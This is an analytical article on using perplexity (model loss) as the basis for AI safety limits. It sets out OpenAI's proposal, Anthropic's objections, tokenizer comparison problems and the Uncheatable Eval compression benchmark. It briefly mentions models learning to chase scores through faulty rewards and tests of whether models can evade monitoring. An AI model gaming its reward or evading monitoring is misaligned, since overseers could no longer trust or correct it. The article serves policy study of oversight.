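Companies first pretrain a base model to predict a very large body of text, then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to bring out particular abilities. Pachocki thinks the abilities come mainly from pretraining. Benchmarks measure the results of the second stage, and each suits only a few generations of models. It would make little sense to run GPT-2 on most modern tests, and by GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests from GPT-2's time. OpenAI has measured perplexity throughout, and he expects it to stay informative.

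He also wants a measure that works regardless of how much of the research AI does. After seeing a model solve a series of open mathematical problems, he thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. He therefore proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that companies would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

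Pachocki's proposal did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters reported that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Choosing the number would be difficult because perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, as Pachocki acknowledges. He says it was not clear in advance that the new abilities would appear at the values where they did. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since the models were improving in many ways at the same time. OpenAI's chart shows that lower loss and new abilities arrived together in 2026, but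 not that one caused the other. This is some reason for caution about the next drop, but no basis for saying what a model at 0.70 will be able to do.

### Improvements that don't change the loss

Pachocki concedes that written step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This is a serious limitation because reasoning accounted for much of the progress between 2023 and 2025. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Epoch AI's index rose 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a span that covers most of that period.

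The most detailed reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on the version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

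| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 index points apart but have almost the same loss. If companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

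Kaplan also warned that a limit would give companies a reason to manipulate the number, and that a limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning. Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. He also suggested a delay before companies use a new model internally to build its successor.

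These objections are decisive against a limit based on perplexity alone, but less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. A company can also calculate the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of a stronger model. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, in a reply that thezvi quotes, thought it much better than limits on computing power alone, because companies keep getting more out of the same computation. Kaplan's post supports this point. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a compute limit at that level would have missed them.

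OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, but record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's index stayed on their trend of 14 points a year. Either the lower loss had not yet led to proportionally better benchmark results, or part of the acceleration is specific to OpenAI or its code.

### Why two laboratories' losses are hard to compare

Companies test their models on different texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the Anthropic and OpenAI curves but not their heights.

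Even on the same text, the loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a 100-byte line of code the same probability, for a total loss of 20. If one model's tokenizer splits the line into 25 tokens and the other's into 20, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is the same as the one between a recent OpenAI model and GPT-3.5, although the two models in the example predicted the line equally well.

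The same effect could distort OpenAI's own chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits its code into fewer tokens, the loss per token would be higher and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

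Microsoft has made the only direct comparison so far. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is valid because Microsoft used the same text and tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. Other companies don't have that access, and giving them the code would weaken the test because nobody could be sure they had kept it out of training. For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the original text in bytes. In the example above, both models would score 0.29.

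### Uncheatable Eval

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, already use a measure of this kind. They treat a language model as a compression program. A standard method called arithmetic coding can turn a model's predictions into a compressed file, and the better the predictions, the smaller the file. The compression rate is the size of the ideal compressed text as a percentage of the original:

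compression rate = 100 × (total loss in bits) / (8 × length in bytes)

The line of code in the example would compress to 28.9 bits from 800, a rate of 3.6%, with either tokenizer.

Tan and colleagues reduce contamination by using newly published text, much as LiveCodeBench uses new programming problems. For the July 2026 edition they collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. They filtered out poor samples and near-duplicates, then shortened each text until it fitted the same token limit under eight different tokenizers. Finally they ran 80 base models on the same samples. These are some of the results, with lower rates better:

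| Model | Parameters (billions) | News | Python code | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 | 7.46% | 4.15% | 6.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 9.0 | 8.60% | 4.51% | 6.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 8.01% | 5.08% | 6.79% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 | 8.23% | 5.96% | 7.59% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 0.8 | 10.81% | 6.27% | 8.62% |

The choice of text affects how models compare. Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, predicted news text from July 2026 better than Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from 2026, but did much worse on Python. Qwen's developers presumably trained it on more code and technical text. Across all 80 models, scores on every pair of text types were strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.97). But once Tan and colleagues removed each model's overall level, results on code and news were almost uncorrelated (−0.015). A limit based only on code, as OpenAI's figures are, would therefore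 be stricter for some models than a limit based on general text.

The length of the text can also change which model scores better. On scientific papers, the recurrent model RWKV7-G1J-7.2B was slightly better than Qwen3-8B-Base near the beginning of a document and clearly worse after 16 kilobytes. Companies that wanted comparable numbers would have to agree on the length of the text as well as its subject.

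Tan and colleagues also compared compression of scientific papers and code with accuracy on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The rank correlation was −0.88, so models that compressed text better usually answered more questions correctly. This reasonably supports Pachocki's claim that prediction tracks ability, though a high correlation is easier to get across a wide range of model sizes. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, which had saturated MMLU long before.

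Uncheatable Eval solves the problem of different tokenizers and tests every model on the same text. It doesn't yet compare the leading laboratories, because the test requires a base model's probabilities and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their products. The companies could run the test themselves on an agreed set of new texts without sharing private code, but an auditor would have to confirm the results. They would also have to rerun their older base models whenever the texts changed, as LiveBench does when its questions change, because next year's news may be harder to predict. New text does not guarantee a clean test, since a new article can repeat an old one. The results would also leave out everything a model gains after pretraining.

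### The unknown floor

Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's code is predictable even in principle, so nobody knows how close the current models are to the lowest possible loss. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to their 80 models that shows how gains shrink with size:

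compression rate = 3.2 × (billions of parameters)^(−0.29) + 5.33

Each tenfold increase in size roughly halves the distance to 5.33%. That value depends on the models in the sample, so it is not a true floor. It fell to 5.02% when Tan and colleagues fitted only the best models of each size, and better training methods could lower it further.

Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a limit set at regular intervals of loss, such as every 0.05, would allow larger and larger jumps in ability between checks. A flattening curve would also be ambiguous, as it was between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss barely moved but the models improved greatly for a different reason.
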